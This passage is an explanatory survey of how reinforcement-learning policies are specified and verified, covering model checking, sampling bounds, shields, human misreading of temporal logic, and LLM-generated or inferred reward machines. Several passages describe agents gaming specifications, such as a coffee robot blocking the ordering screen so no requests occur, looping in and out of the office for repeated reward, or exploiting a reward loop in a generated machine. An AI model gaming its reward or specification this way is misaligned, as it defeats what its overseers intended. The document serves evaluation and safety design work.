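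The equations involve only the actions that the policy chooses. COOL-MC, a tool that connects trained policies to the model checker Storm, starts in the initial state, queries the policy for an action, adds the states that this action could lead to, and repeats this until it finds no new states. The result is a Markov chain, which is an MDP with the choices removed. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) contrasts this with simulation, which estimates the probability from a sample of runs. Storm computes it from the whole chain, up to a small numerical error.

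Two studies from 2026 apply this kind of check to neural networks. In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) trained a network with four layers of 512 units to maintain three bridges over 20 years on a shared budget. Each bridge has a condition rating from 9 (excellent) to 0 (failed), and Gross checked whether any bridge ever fails. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026), Gross checked a network of the same size that chooses doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. The check used a model built from about 17,000 patient records.

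| | Bridges | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| States in the full model | 156,579 | 717 |
| Transitions in the full model | 50.9 million | 112,821 |
| States in the policy's Markov chain | 27,856 | 717 |
| Transitions in the policy's Markov chain | 227,468 | 35,045 |
| Result for the trained policy | 3.55% chance of a bridge failing | 87.51% chance of survival |
| Best result of any policy | 0% | 87.51% |

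The bridge check took 51 seconds in a container with 16 GB of memory. It revealed a weakness that the training reward alone would not have shown, since another policy could have avoided all failures. The sepsis result is less surprising because Gross first trained the network to copy an optimal policy computed by Storm, then replaced any non-optimal action during further training.

Both properties are about eventually reaching some state of the model, so neither check needed an automaton. A task with several stages does need one, and pairing it with the model multiplies the number of states to check. Pairing the bridge model with the 1,162-state automaton that Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues measured would give up to 182 million pairs of states, although a single policy might reach far fewer.

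Most tools for verifying neural policies avoid this growth by checking one decision at a time, according to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026). For a robot facing an obstacle, such a tool can prove that no sensor reading within a given range of noise makes the network choose "forward". The proof needs no model of the environment. The tool could show that an agent beside a decoration never steps onto it, but it can't show that the agent delivers the coffee, because that depends on a sequence of decisions. Marzari and colleagues found no standard benchmarks for checks over many steps, so it is hard to say how large a task the best tools can handle.

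A declared machine state makes a policy's memory easier to check. If a policy keeps its memory in a recurrent network, the evaluator has to consider every hidden state that a real history could produce, and Marzari and colleagues report that existing methods often include impossible ones. COOL-MC doesn't support policies with memory. Gross suggests adding the relevant history to the state as extra features, which the product MDP already does by including the machine state.

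Continuous environments have infinitely many states, so no tool can list them. An evaluator can instead look for a certificate, a function that assigns every state a nonnegative number and obeys rules that a program can check. For "visit the mail room again and again", the number could be the expected number of steps to the mail room. On average, it falls by one with each step outside the mail room and can rise only when the agent is there. Since it can't fall below 0, the agent returns to the mail room with probability 1. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) extends such certificates from tasks that a policy satisfies with probability 1 to tasks with any required probability.

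Certificates are hard to find, but training may produce them as a by-product. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with a suitable reward and under certain conditions, if a policy satisfies its specification with probability 1, subtracting its value function from a constant gives a certificate. The proof covers continuous environments, but the experiments used only a finite gridworld. The paper also explains that certificates are needed because training can stop at a policy that isn't optimal. Existing methods may guarantee that the optimal policy maximises the satisfaction probability, but outside finite environments they guarantee nothing about a suboptimal one.

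### Estimating the probability from sampled runs

Without a model of the environment, the evaluator can run the policy many times and count violations. If the true violation rate were 1% or more, the chance of seeing no violations in 299 runs would be at most 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 4.95%. An evaluator who sees none can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% requires 2,995 runs without a violation. If one of the 299 runs has a violation, the bound rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

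Estimating the satisfaction probability itself takes more runs. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)*, give a formula for the number of runs k that puts the estimate within ε of the true probability, with a chance of error of at most δ:

k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the number of runs k is 738. Halving ε quadruples k. The formula is simple but gives more runs than necessary, so Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval instead. For ε = 0.01, the interval needs at most 9,701 runs, compared with 18,445 for the formula.

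The choice of method affects the accuracy of the result as well as the computation required. The confidence interval in most textbooks uses a normal approximation, which would put the violation rate at exactly 0 after 299 runs without a violation. Another common mistake is to recompute the interval after every run and stop once it is narrow enough, which makes the result wrong more often than the stated confidence allows. An evaluator should therefore fix the number of runs in advance. Budde and colleagues examined the default methods of existing tools and found that only two of the ten that accept a target precision used a provably correct one.

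These numbers are also valid only if the runs are independent and come from the same distribution. For this reason, *CORE-RL* (2026) resets the simulator to a fresh random state before each episode when it applies the Clopper–Pearson interval to policies the evaluator can't look inside. An agent that keeps learning between runs would violate these conditions.

Each run also has to be long enough to show whether the formula holds. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of breaking a decoration at each step. It has about a 74% chance of completing 299 runs of 100 steps without breaking one. If it does, the evaluator can correctly report that fewer than 1% of 100-step runs contain a violation. But the agent's probability of satisfying G ¬d over an infinite run is 0.

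*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) shows that an evaluator could close this gap by knowing the recurrence time, which is how long a run must be before its behaviour almost certainly matches what the agent would do forever. With ε = 0.05, 738 runs of that length estimate the satisfaction probability to within 0.1, including an error of up to 0.05 from the limited length. If the evaluator knows only the number of states and the smallest transition probability, the run length needed to guarantee this can be very large. For five states and a smallest probability of 0.1, the paper's formula gives about 3.7 million steps.

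### When the deployment environment differs

Model checking and sampling both describe a policy in a particular environment. If the floor beside the office is wetter than in the model, so that the agent slides into the decoration with probability 0.15 and succeeds with probability 0.7, the chance of a delivery falls from 94% to 82%, even though the policy and the specification are unchanged. The earlier calculation holds only for the dry floor. Likewise, 299 clean runs on the dry floor don't bound the violation rate on the wet floor, however high the stated confidence.

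This limits both of Gross's results. The bridge model uses invented deterioration rates, and the sepsis model reflects how hospitals treated patients between 2001 and 2012. Gross warns that policies verified on the sepsis model may not transfer to real clinics, and that nobody should use the benchmark to guide treatment. Marzari and colleagues list the mismatch between model and environment as an open problem, including whether a guarantee should cover one environment or a set.

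The most direct remedy is to collect new runs in the environment where the policy will be used. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) computes a lower bound on a robot policy's success rate in a new environment from as few runs as possible. This works when failures have minor consequences, but a hospital can't run a treatment policy 299 times to find out whether it harms patients.

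### Blocking unsafe actions with a shield

An evaluator who doesn't trust a policy to follow a safety rule can add a shield to the policy, which is a program that blocks actions likely to violate the rule, during training or afterwards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) introduced the method for safety rules written in temporal logic.

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a version for environments with chance events. Before training, software computes a risk for every state and action, which is the probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible:

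risk(s, a) = the sum over next states s′ of p(s′ | s, a) · (the lowest achievable probability of violation from s′)

The user sets a threshold, and the shield allows only actions whose risk doesn't exceed it. For example, with a threshold of 0.05, the shield would block a step down that has a 0.1 probability of sliding the agent into a decoration, but allow a step left that carries no risk. The shield can remove a blocked action before the agent chooses, or replace it with a safe one afterward. If every action's risk exceeds the threshold, the shield allows only the least risky ones.

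The threshold applies to each decision, not to the whole run. An agent that takes a 4% risk of a violation at every step never exceeds a threshold of 5%, but after 20 steps it has a 56% chance of at least one violation. Ruling out violations requires a threshold of 0 and a starting state from which the agent can avoid them with certainty.

If the safety rule depends on the past, the shield needs a progress state too. A rule such as "enter the server room only after getting permission" allows entry in one machine state and forbids it in another. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) describes the standard construction, which combines a model of the environment with an automaton for the rule and treats the result as a game. The shield allows an action only if the agent can stay safe afterwards, whatever the environment does.

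The shield works even when the policy is a large neural network, because it doesn't depend on how the policy chooses actions. It does depend on the model of the environment. If the model leaves out the slippery floor, the shield will allow the step that breaks the decoration. The model can omit anything irrelevant to the rule, so a model for protecting decorations must include the agent's position and movements but not the mail. Someone still has to write the model and the function that converts the agent's observations into its states. Pranger and Könighofer generate models automatically for a family of gridworlds, but they describe modelling as the main work that remains for other environments.

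A shield can't make an agent finish its task, since an agent that never moves violates no safety rule. It also complicates the evaluator's other checks, because the log of a shielded run may contain no violations either because the policy is safe or because the shield kept blocking its unsafe actions. To distinguish these cases, the evaluator needs a log of both the actions the policy proposed and those the agent carried out.

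### What a passing policy may still be doing

All these checks concern what an agent does and give no information about its reasons. The sepsis policy, for example, matched the best survival probability that any policy could achieve in the model. When Gross examined which inputs affected its choices, the most important one in 93.4% of states was the amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. The policy may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose largely without using information about the patient's condition. This does not lower the survival probability in the model, but it could fail with patients for whom the last dose is a poor guide.

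The checks also can't show whether a policy uses the machine state. An agent could walk a fixed circuit of the office building that passes the coffee machine, then the office, and avoids the decorations. It would deliver coffee every time while choosing its moves from its position alone. Its logs would contain the same sequence of machine states as those of an agent that acts on the machine state, and both would have a satisfaction probability of 1. The two agents would behave differently if the coffee machine moved to the other side of the corridor.

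An evaluator has to change an input to find out whether a policy uses it. Gross did this with the bridge policy by altering the year it received so that every year appeared to be among the last four of the plan. The chance of a bridge failing rose from 3.55% to 7.5%, which suggests that the policy neglects maintenance when the year input indicates that the episode will end soon. An evaluator could do the same with a machine state by holding it at "no coffee yet" for the whole run. The agent on the fixed circuit would still deliver its coffee, while an agent that relies on the machine state would probably keep going back to the coffee machine.

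## Can readers tell whether a specification says what was meant?

A run can satisfy a specification that doesn't match what its author wanted. Checking for that match is called validation, and it takes a person who knows what was wanted. Formulas and small machines seem well suited to validation because every symbol in them has a fixed meaning. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, looked for evidence that people can read them. They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed that temporal-logic specifications are interpretable, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors.

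### Judging a whole specification

Siu and colleagues ran their own test with 62 adults, 13 of whom knew formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. The specifications used signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL that can compare measured quantities with thresholds and put time limits on its operators. Each participant saw a map for a game of capture the flag and a specification for the blue team's plans, and had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win. The three possible answers were that every such plan would win, that at least one would lose, and that no plan met the specification.

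Participants judged 30 cases each and got 45% right on average. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so a person who answered "yes" every time would have averaged about 50%.

Participants also tended to make the more dangerous error, accepting a faulty specification. They usually recognised a valid specification, but when a specification allowed the blue team to lose, they usually missed it. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. A reader could make the same mistake with F c ∧ F o as a specification for delivering coffee. The first run that comes to mind, getting coffee and then going to the office, satisfies it. A run that visits the office first and ends at the coffee machine also satisfies it, without delivering any coffee.

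People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were very confident even when they were wrong. Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main difficulty.

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve on this by making people justify their answers. Each of the 55 participants judged ten specifications as "valid" or "invalid". Two groups had to draw runs on the map before answering, either three winning runs for "valid" or one losing run for "invalid". For one of these groups, a monitor rejected any run that broke the specification.

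| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Draws runs, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Draws runs, monitor checks them | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than chance, but the differences between them were not significant. In the group without feedback, 34% of the drawn runs broke the specification. When the specification was invalid, people who wrongly called it valid were more likely to have drawn runs that obeyed it. They understood the rule well enough to follow it but had not found the run that loses.

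Both experiments used an artificial game, a single session and mostly beginners, so the percentages may not apply to engineers who work with one system for years.

### Judging one trace at a time

People do better on smaller questions, such as translating a formula to or from English. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the research for *Little Tricky Logic* after two of them attended a robotics talk that introduced LTL with a mistake neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. In one round of their surveys, 57 students who had taken lectures on LTL mistranslated formulas into English 23% of the time and English into formulas 47% of the time. For 29 researchers with some experience of LTL, the figures were 15% and 28%.

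Later surveys by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, covered LTLf as well. These are the shares of wrong answers:

| Respondents | Does this trace satisfy the formula? | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 students on an LTLf course, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| 18 students on the same course, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
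| 24 people surveyed through an LTLf research symposium | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| 31 beginners, before any lecture on LTL | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| 24 beginners on the same course, after a lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The groups answered different sets of questions, and the researchers were short of time, so the table doesn't show that students read better than experts. In every group, though, people found it easiest to judge a given trace and hardest to write a formula. A trained reader can usually tell whether one run satisfies a short formula. Validation is harder because the reader also has to work out which runs to check.

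### Recurrent misreadings

Many of the wrong answers fall into a few patterns. Most of the survey questions were about coloured lights, so the examples here restate the mistakes using the office. The proposition *motor* means the robot's motor is running, and c, o, d and m stand for coffee, office, a broken decoration and the mail room.

| Formula | What people take it to mean | What it means |
|---|---|---|
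| motor U o | The motor stops at the office. | The motor runs at least until the office, and may keep running. |
| (¬d) U o | No decoration breaks before the office, if the agent ever gets there. | The agent must also reach the office. |
| c → F o | Whenever the agent gets coffee, it reaches the office then or later. | This applies only to coffee at the very first position. |
| F(c ∧ o) | The agent gets coffee and then reaches the office. | Both must be true at the same step. |
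| F(c ∧ X G ¬c) | The agent gets coffee exactly once. | The agent gets coffee at least once and eventually stops getting it. |
| G ¬X X X m | The agent never spends three steps in a row in the mail room. | The agent is never in the mail room from the fourth position on. |
| G(c → X(¬c ∧ X c)), on finite traces | After each coffee there is a step without coffee, then coffee again, so the run needs at least three steps. | Only a run with no coffee at all satisfies it, since every coffee requires another one two steps later. |

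About half of the 57 students forgot that "until" requires its second condition to come true, and so did two of the researchers. The "exactly once" mistake is also common among experts. Of the 24 wrong answers of this kind in the later surveys, eight came from the symposium group. A correct formula for "exactly once" on infinite traces is (¬c) U (c ∧ X G ¬c), which rules out any coffee before the required one.

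The missing "always" in the third row was the most common error in a larger set of answers. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes an online tutor whose 254 users had answered 2,261 questions, 23% of them incorrectly. In 29% of the wrong answers, the user assumed an "always" that the formula didn't contain.

Part of the difficulty is that the English word "until" is ambiguous. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) compares "the robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full" with "the robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination". The first sentence allows the robot to stay in the dock after its battery is full, while many listeners would take the second to mean that the motor switches off on arrival. People work out the difference from what they know about docks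 and motors.

A plain-language version can't always settle what a formula should say, because it can be ambiguous itself. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) gives the instruction "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A", and accepts two formulas as correct. The first requires the robot to avoid A whichever goal it chooses, and the second requires this only if it goes to C. A robot that drives through A to reach B satisfies the second formula but violates the first, and only the person who gave the instruction knows which formula is right.

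### What a correct reading can still miss

Some specifications go wrong even though everyone reads them correctly. Suppose an office robot delivers coffee on request, and its specification is

G(r → F a),

where r means that somebody requests coffee and a means that the robot delivers it. Every request is eventually answered. A robot that parks in front of the ordering screen so that nobody can use it satisfies the formula perfectly, because there are no requests to answer. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. A reader can know the definition of "if … then" and still approve the formula, because they picture an office where people keep asking for coffee.

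Adding F r ("somebody eventually requests coffee") doesn't fix this, because the robot could let one person order and then block the screen for good, or press the button itself. Adding a proposition for a blocked screen and forbidding it is safer, but someone has to think of the robot blocking the screen first.

Omitted requirements are harder still to notice. The coffee formula forbids broken decorations but doesn't mention spilled coffee, so a robot that spills coffee along the corridor can still satisfy it. Unless a proposition records spills, the trace won't show them either. Such omissions may matter more than mistakes in the logic. Hurley and colleagues cite the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's observation that nearly all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements, not faulty implementation.

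"Eventually" also sets no deadline. A delivery at step 10 million satisfies F o, and a robot can keep putting the delivery off without violating the formula in any finite log. With a reward machine, a discount factor below 1 reduces the value of a late delivery, but lateness never counts as failure. If the specification's writer means "within 50 steps", the specification has to include that limit.

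On finite traces, the end of the run can act as the deadline. In their later paper, Greenman and colleagues give the example of a philosopher who must eat her ice cream before it melts. If the trace ends when the ice cream melts, the formula only has to require that whenever she wants to eat, she eventually does. This works as long as the agent can't delay the end of the trace.

### Aids for the reader

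A vacuity check tests whether each part of a formula affected the result. In the coffee-request example, software replaces "the robot eventually delivers" with "false" and checks the policy again. The new formula, G(r → false), means that no request ever occurs. If the policy satisfies this too, the delivery requirement made no difference, and the software issues a warning. The check catches the robot that always blocks the screen. However, it also flags a harmless robot in an office where nobody orders coffee, and it misses a robot that blocks all but one order a year. As Greenman and colleagues note, a formula can pass such checks and still be wrong because its author misunderstood the logic.

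Specification patterns help at the writing stage. The writer picks a tested template, such as "whenever … happens, … eventually follows", and fills in the blanks instead of composing a formula. The lecture slides *Specification Checking* describe a widely known set of patterns that Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett drew from over 500 published specifications. Good experimental evidence supports using patterns. In *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic*, Czepa, Amiri and colleagues (2019) had 215 participants write specifications in LTL, in a language for processing events, or with patterns, and the pattern versions were more correct overall. A template would prevent the missing "always", but the robot that blocks the screen satisfies the template above just as it satisfies the formula.

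Other aids explain or draw a finished formula. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes short explanations that link each part of a formula to the original requirement, along with timeline drawings. Readers may like these aids without becoming more accurate, as happened with indented text in the capture-the-flag study. A drawing can also introduce new misunderstandings. In their later surveys, Greenman and colleagues chose not to give respondents a link to an LTL visualiser because nobody had validated it.

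Generated example runs look more promising, because judging one run at a time is easier than judging what a formula means for all runs. The program *STL Debugger* displays runs that satisfy a formula. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) reports that its authors, who have backgrounds in logic, found the program useful while formalising dangerous traffic situations for automated driving. This is their own experience and not a controlled test.

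Prasad, Austen and colleagues went further with a tool called PICK, which chooses the examples that matter. It starts with several candidate formulas for the same sentence, for instance from a language model. For a pair of candidates, it computes runs that one accepts and the other rejects, and asks the user whether each run should count. Take the two formulas for getting coffee exactly once. The run

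{c}, {c}, {}, {}, …

satisfies F(c ∧ X G ¬c) but not (¬c) U (c ∧ X G ¬c). Anyone who wants exactly one coffee can reject this run without knowing any logic, and the first formula loses ground.

In the user study, people with essentially no knowledge of LTL classified a median of 13 runs when there were nine candidate formulas, 10 when there were seven and 8 when there were three. Prasad and colleagues report that classifying runs worked significantly better than showing users the formulas. It also helped reveal when none of the candidates was right. They argue that asking a person to confirm a formula achieves little, because laziness and trust in automation lead people to approve whatever they see.

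People have to be able to answer the questions, so *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) searches short traces first and can leave out those that the environment could never produce. Each answer eliminates one of two formulas, so a single careless reply can discard the correct one. Multiple-choice questions may reduce such mistakes. *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) found that 18 computer science students answered multiple-choice questions about a program's behaviour significantly more accurately than questions about inputs and outputs, in about the same time. The study used ordinary programs, so the advantage may not carry over to traces.

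All these tools show only what the propositions record. If none of the candidate specifications includes a proposition for spills, a spill can't distinguish between them, so the tools never show the user one.

A reader can also review a small machine state by state. The four-state coffee automaton has two working states, and its table groups the labels into five columns, so a reviewer has ten entries to check. For each entry, the reviewer decides where the task should stand after that label. The reviewer therefore has to consider cases that someone reading the formula might never imagine, such as coffee and office on the same label. The experiments described here tested formulas, text and decision trees, so their accuracy figures don't show how well people would review automata this way. The method is also impractical for large automata. With ten propositions and no grouping of labels, the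 1,162-state automaton from the multi-task experiments would have about 1.2 million entries.

### Compared with reward code and reward models

None of this shows that formulas are harder to read than the alternatives. Participants in the two capture-the-flag studies were not asked to read reward code or examine a learned reward model, and people also misjudge those. More people can read Python than LTL, so code may be the better choice for a human reader when the task is short and has few stages.

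Suppose the reward code gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent is at the office and the variable *has_coffee* is true, but the programmer forgot to reset the variable after a delivery. The line that gives the reward looks right, but an agent can fetch one coffee and step in and out of the office for the rest of the episode, collecting a reward at each visit. In a simple reward machine, the same mistake appears as a transition from state u₁ back to itself that gives a reward of 1. Software can list every loop that gives a reward, so the reviewer only has to decide which are intended. No general method can do this for arbitrary code, though tests might find the fault. A learned reward model has no line or transition to inspect, so the evaluator has to score sample runs and hope that one of them includes this behavior.

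Neither a formula nor reward code can penalise a spill that nobody thought to record. A learned reward model might penalise it if its input shows the floor and the people who rated its training examples disliked spills. But it might equally have learned to penalise any wet floor, including one that cleaners have just mopped.

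## Can the specification be generated or learned?

Writing a specification by hand takes skill, but a language model can instead translate a plain-language request into a machine or a formula, or an algorithm can infer a machine from logged runs and their rewards. A handwritten specification is its author's own statement of the task, even if it is badly worded. When a model translates a request, the person has declared only the request itself, and the formal version is the model's interpretation until somebody checks it. An inferred machine summarises what earned rewards in the logged runs. Nobody has declared the task in this case, so a person has to decide afterwards whether the machine describes the task they wanted.

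### Machines written by a foundation model

In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) used foundation models (large general-purpose models such as GPT-4o) to generate whole reward machines. The model takes a task description and a picture of the environment and generates the machine, a Python function to detect each event, and a plain-language instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key". A second model reviews the draft over several rounds, and a person can do this instead.

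The agent receives the environment's reward plus the reward machine's. Its policy also receives a numerical encoding of the current instruction, so it can reuse what it learned in one machine when a similar instruction appears in another. In a demonstration, an agent trained on two tasks solved a third that recombined their steps, without further training.

On the three hardest grid-world tests, which were puzzles with keys and locked doors, agents with a generated machine earned near-perfect rewards. The baselines made no progress: a standard deep Q-learning agent (DQN), the same agent with a curiosity bonus, and ReAct, in which a language model chooses the actions itself. In Craftium, a 3D world modelled on Minecraft, an agent with a generated machine consistently gathered wood, stone and iron and then mined a diamond, while the same algorithm without the machine made almost no progress.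 On most of the simulated robot-arm tasks in Meta-World, the machine raised success rates above those of an agent rewarded only for finishing the task. Each result averages three training runs. None of the baselines used a handwritten machine, so the experiments show that generated machines help but not how they compare with ones written by an expert.

People corrected the generated machines in three of the seven settings that the paper lists:

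| Setting | Human correction |
|---|---|
| DoorKey | None. A person confirmed the machine after three rounds |
| UnlockPickup | Added a missing transition for an agent that drops the key |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | None |
| KeyCorridor | Asked for more intermediate rewards |
| Craftium | None |
| XLand-MiniGrid, 1,000 tasks | None. Another language model judged the results |
| Meta-World, all tasks | Rescaled rewards that led the robot to grasp the object and leave it there |

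Good training results don't show that a machine is correct, partly because the environment's own reward also guides the agent. Creus Castanver and colleagues argue that a generated machine leaves the best policy unchanged under two conditions. No loop through the machine may give a positive total reward, and the final reward must exceed anything the agent can collect without finishing. They state that all their machines have no such loops, but the Meta-World machine printed in the paper has one:

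| Event | Machine state after | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper comes near the object | u₁ | +0.20 |
| Gripper grasps the object | u₂ | +0.40 |
| Gripper lets go | u₀ | −0.40 |

Each round earns 0.20 and ends in the initial state. Ignoring discounting, eight rounds earn 1.60, more than the 1.50 for completing the task. Letting go cancels the reward for grasping but mistakenly leaves the one for coming near. Sending the machine back to u₁ instead of u₀ would fix this. The paper doesn't report any agent exploiting the loop.

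The printed Craftium machine has a different fault. Its transitions lead from wood to stone, iron and diamond, but its list of rewards attaches the last three rewards to transitions that don't exist. As printed, the machine rewards only wood. The agent learned the whole sequence, so the mistake is probably in the printed version, not the code that ran. Software could quickly find both faults by adding up the rewards around each loop and checking that every rewarded transition exists.

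Faults in the event detectors are harder to see because the machine itself doesn't show them. In one of the key-and-door puzzles, the generated detector for "entered the goal room" checks whether the agent is in the leftmost five columns, and a code comment calls this an "example check". Writing detectors is also a separate skill from writing machines. On the 1,000 XLand-MiniGrid tasks, larger models were more often fully correct, but Mistral-Small was better at producing a valid machine than at producing correct detectors.

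### Translating plain language into temporal logic

Other tools translate a request into a formula, which a compiler turns into an automaton. One of the earlier tools based on language models, nl2spec (2023), lets the user correct the translation over several rounds.

Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, measured how often newer models produce the correct formula. They generated 897 different formulas at random, used fixed rules to translate them into English, and had language models paraphrase the results. A translation counted as correct if it was logically equivalent to the original formula, even if it was written differently.

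| Model | No examples in the prompt | Six examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.7% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0% | 59.4% |
| Mistral Medium | 51.3% | 53.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.5% | 46.7% |

Translation succeeded less often for larger formulas, more deeply nested temporal operators, and larger automata. The length of the English sentence mattered less. These results may understate how well translation works in practice, because random formulas are more unusual than most real requirements and stronger models have since been released.

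Some of the errors came from the English wording. The researchers reviewed the sentences that no model had translated correctly and rewrote 29.3% of the paraphrases, which raised average success by about ten percentage points. Some disagreements are matters of convention. One example in the prompt pairs "If prop_1 holds, then from that point on prop_2 must always hold" with the formula p₁ → G p₂. Many people would expect an "always" at the front, so that the rule applies whenever p₁ comes true.

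Translation is harder when the model also has to connect words to propositions, such as which proposition "the blue region" refers to. Claude Opus 4.7 had a success rate of 48.4% at translating instructions for a simulated robot. The later stages of the pipeline were much more reliable. The software found a controller for 97.3% of the correctly translated instructions that it supported, and every controller satisfied its formula. This guarantee covers only the formula, so it helps little if the instruction was mistranslated.

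Automatic checks catch only some mistranslations. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a translator that restricts its output to valid syntax and repairs errors. Of its outputs, 86.2% were well-formed, satisfiable and not trivially true, but only 27.8% had the intended meaning, so more than half passed all three checks and were still wrong. The older models it was compared with did worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given five examples, reached 15.4%.

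A wrong formula can look reasonable. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, several models reversed the "if … then" in the same requirement. For the office robot, this would turn "if somebody requests coffee, the robot eventually delivers it" into "if the robot eventually delivers coffee, somebody is requesting it now". A robot that never delivers anything satisfies the second rule. Another requirement allowed only the person who started a call to talk, while others could only listen. The models often formalised only one half.

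Example runs can expose such mistakes. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) supplies runs that should satisfy each formula and runs that shouldn't, so that a system can test its own translations without human help. A run with a coffee request and no delivery would expose the reversed rule. But a translation can classify every example correctly and still misclassify another run.

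Bayat and colleagues' software instead converts the generated formula back into English by fixed rules and asks the user to confirm it before building a controller. They have not yet measured how many errors this catches, and people tend to approve what they are shown.

### Inferring a machine from rewarded runs

When nobody can describe the task in words or symbols, an algorithm can look for a machine that reproduces the rewards in a set of logged runs. Many machines can do this, but the easiest to build memorises every run and so gives no guidance about new ones. Algorithms therefore usually look for the machine with the fewest states.

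Here are three short runs from the office, with c for coffee and o for office:

| Trace | Rewards |
|---|---|
| {o} | 0 |
| {c}, {o} | 0, 1 |
| {c}, {}, {o} | 0, 0, 1 |

One state isn't enough, because reaching the office first earns 0 in one run and 1 in another. Two states are: coffee leads from u₀ to u₁, and the office gives a reward of 1 only in u₁. But the runs don't show what happens after a delivery, and two machines fit equally well:

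- Machine A returns to u₀ after a delivery, so the agent needs fresh coffee for the next reward.
- Machine B stays in u₁, so the agent earns 1 every time it enters the office again.

Other machines also fit the runs. With three possible labels, a two-state machine has six transitions, and the runs determine where only two of them lead. Each of the other four could lead to either state, which gives 2⁴ = 16 machines, before counting rewards that no run has tested. The trace {c}, {o}, {o} would distinguish A from B, since its last reward is 0 under A and 1 under B. If every episode ends at the first delivery, this trace can't occur and the difference has no effect.

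An algorithm can find a small machine by first merging the shared beginnings of the runs into a tree, as *Learning Reward Machines* (2021) describes, and then assigning a machine state to each node. The tree for these three runs has six nodes. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* gives two methods. The first uses a logic solver to check whether any one-state machine fits, then any two-state machine, and so on. It finds the smallest machine, but the problem is NP-complete, so the method becomes impractical for large samples. The second treats the tree as a machine and merges its states as long as the rewards still fit. It is faster but may miss the smallest machine.

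The paper's algorithm, JIRP, learns the reward machine and the policy together. The agent trains with its current guess at the machine. When a run earns rewards that don't match this guess, JIRP adds the run to its sample and infers a new machine. In the office environment, JIRP reached an optimal policy within 150,000 steps, while two baselines that didn't infer a machine reached 60% of the optimal reward after 200,000.

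JIRP provably converges to an optimal policy if it always finds the smallest machine and episodes are long enough. For a 108-cell office and a four-state machine, the theorem assumes episodes of about 3 × 10³³ steps. The experiments got good results with 1,000-step episodes and the faster inference method, but the theorem covers neither, so the support for this setup is empirical.

ISA, the method in *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*, uses inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that explain a set of examples. It learns from how runs end rather than from numerical rewards. The automaton must finish in its accepting state on runs that reach the goal and in its rejecting state on runs that fail permanently. Whenever the current automaton misclassifies a run, ISA learns a new one with as few states as possible. Agents trained this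 way eventually earned about as much reward as agents given a handcrafted automaton. The learned automaton is also easier to audit than a machine fitted only to rewards, because it has separate states for success and failure. ISA and JIRP both assume that labels are correct, but a later method, Prob-IRM, does not.

### Noisy rewards

Exact matching also fails if the rewards are noisy. Suppose a coffee delivery earns anything from 0.9 to 1.1. Two runs with the trace {c}, {o} might earn 0.95 and 1.04, and no ordinary reward machine can output both rewards for the same trace. If one run contains an extra step, a machine can fit both, but only by adding states that encode the noise as part of the task.

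*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* handles noisy rewards by letting each transition output a probability distribution over rewards. A machine fits a run if every observed reward lies within a known distance of the expected reward. Two machines with the same expected rewards lead to the same optimal policy, so the algorithm doesn't have to recover the exact distributions.

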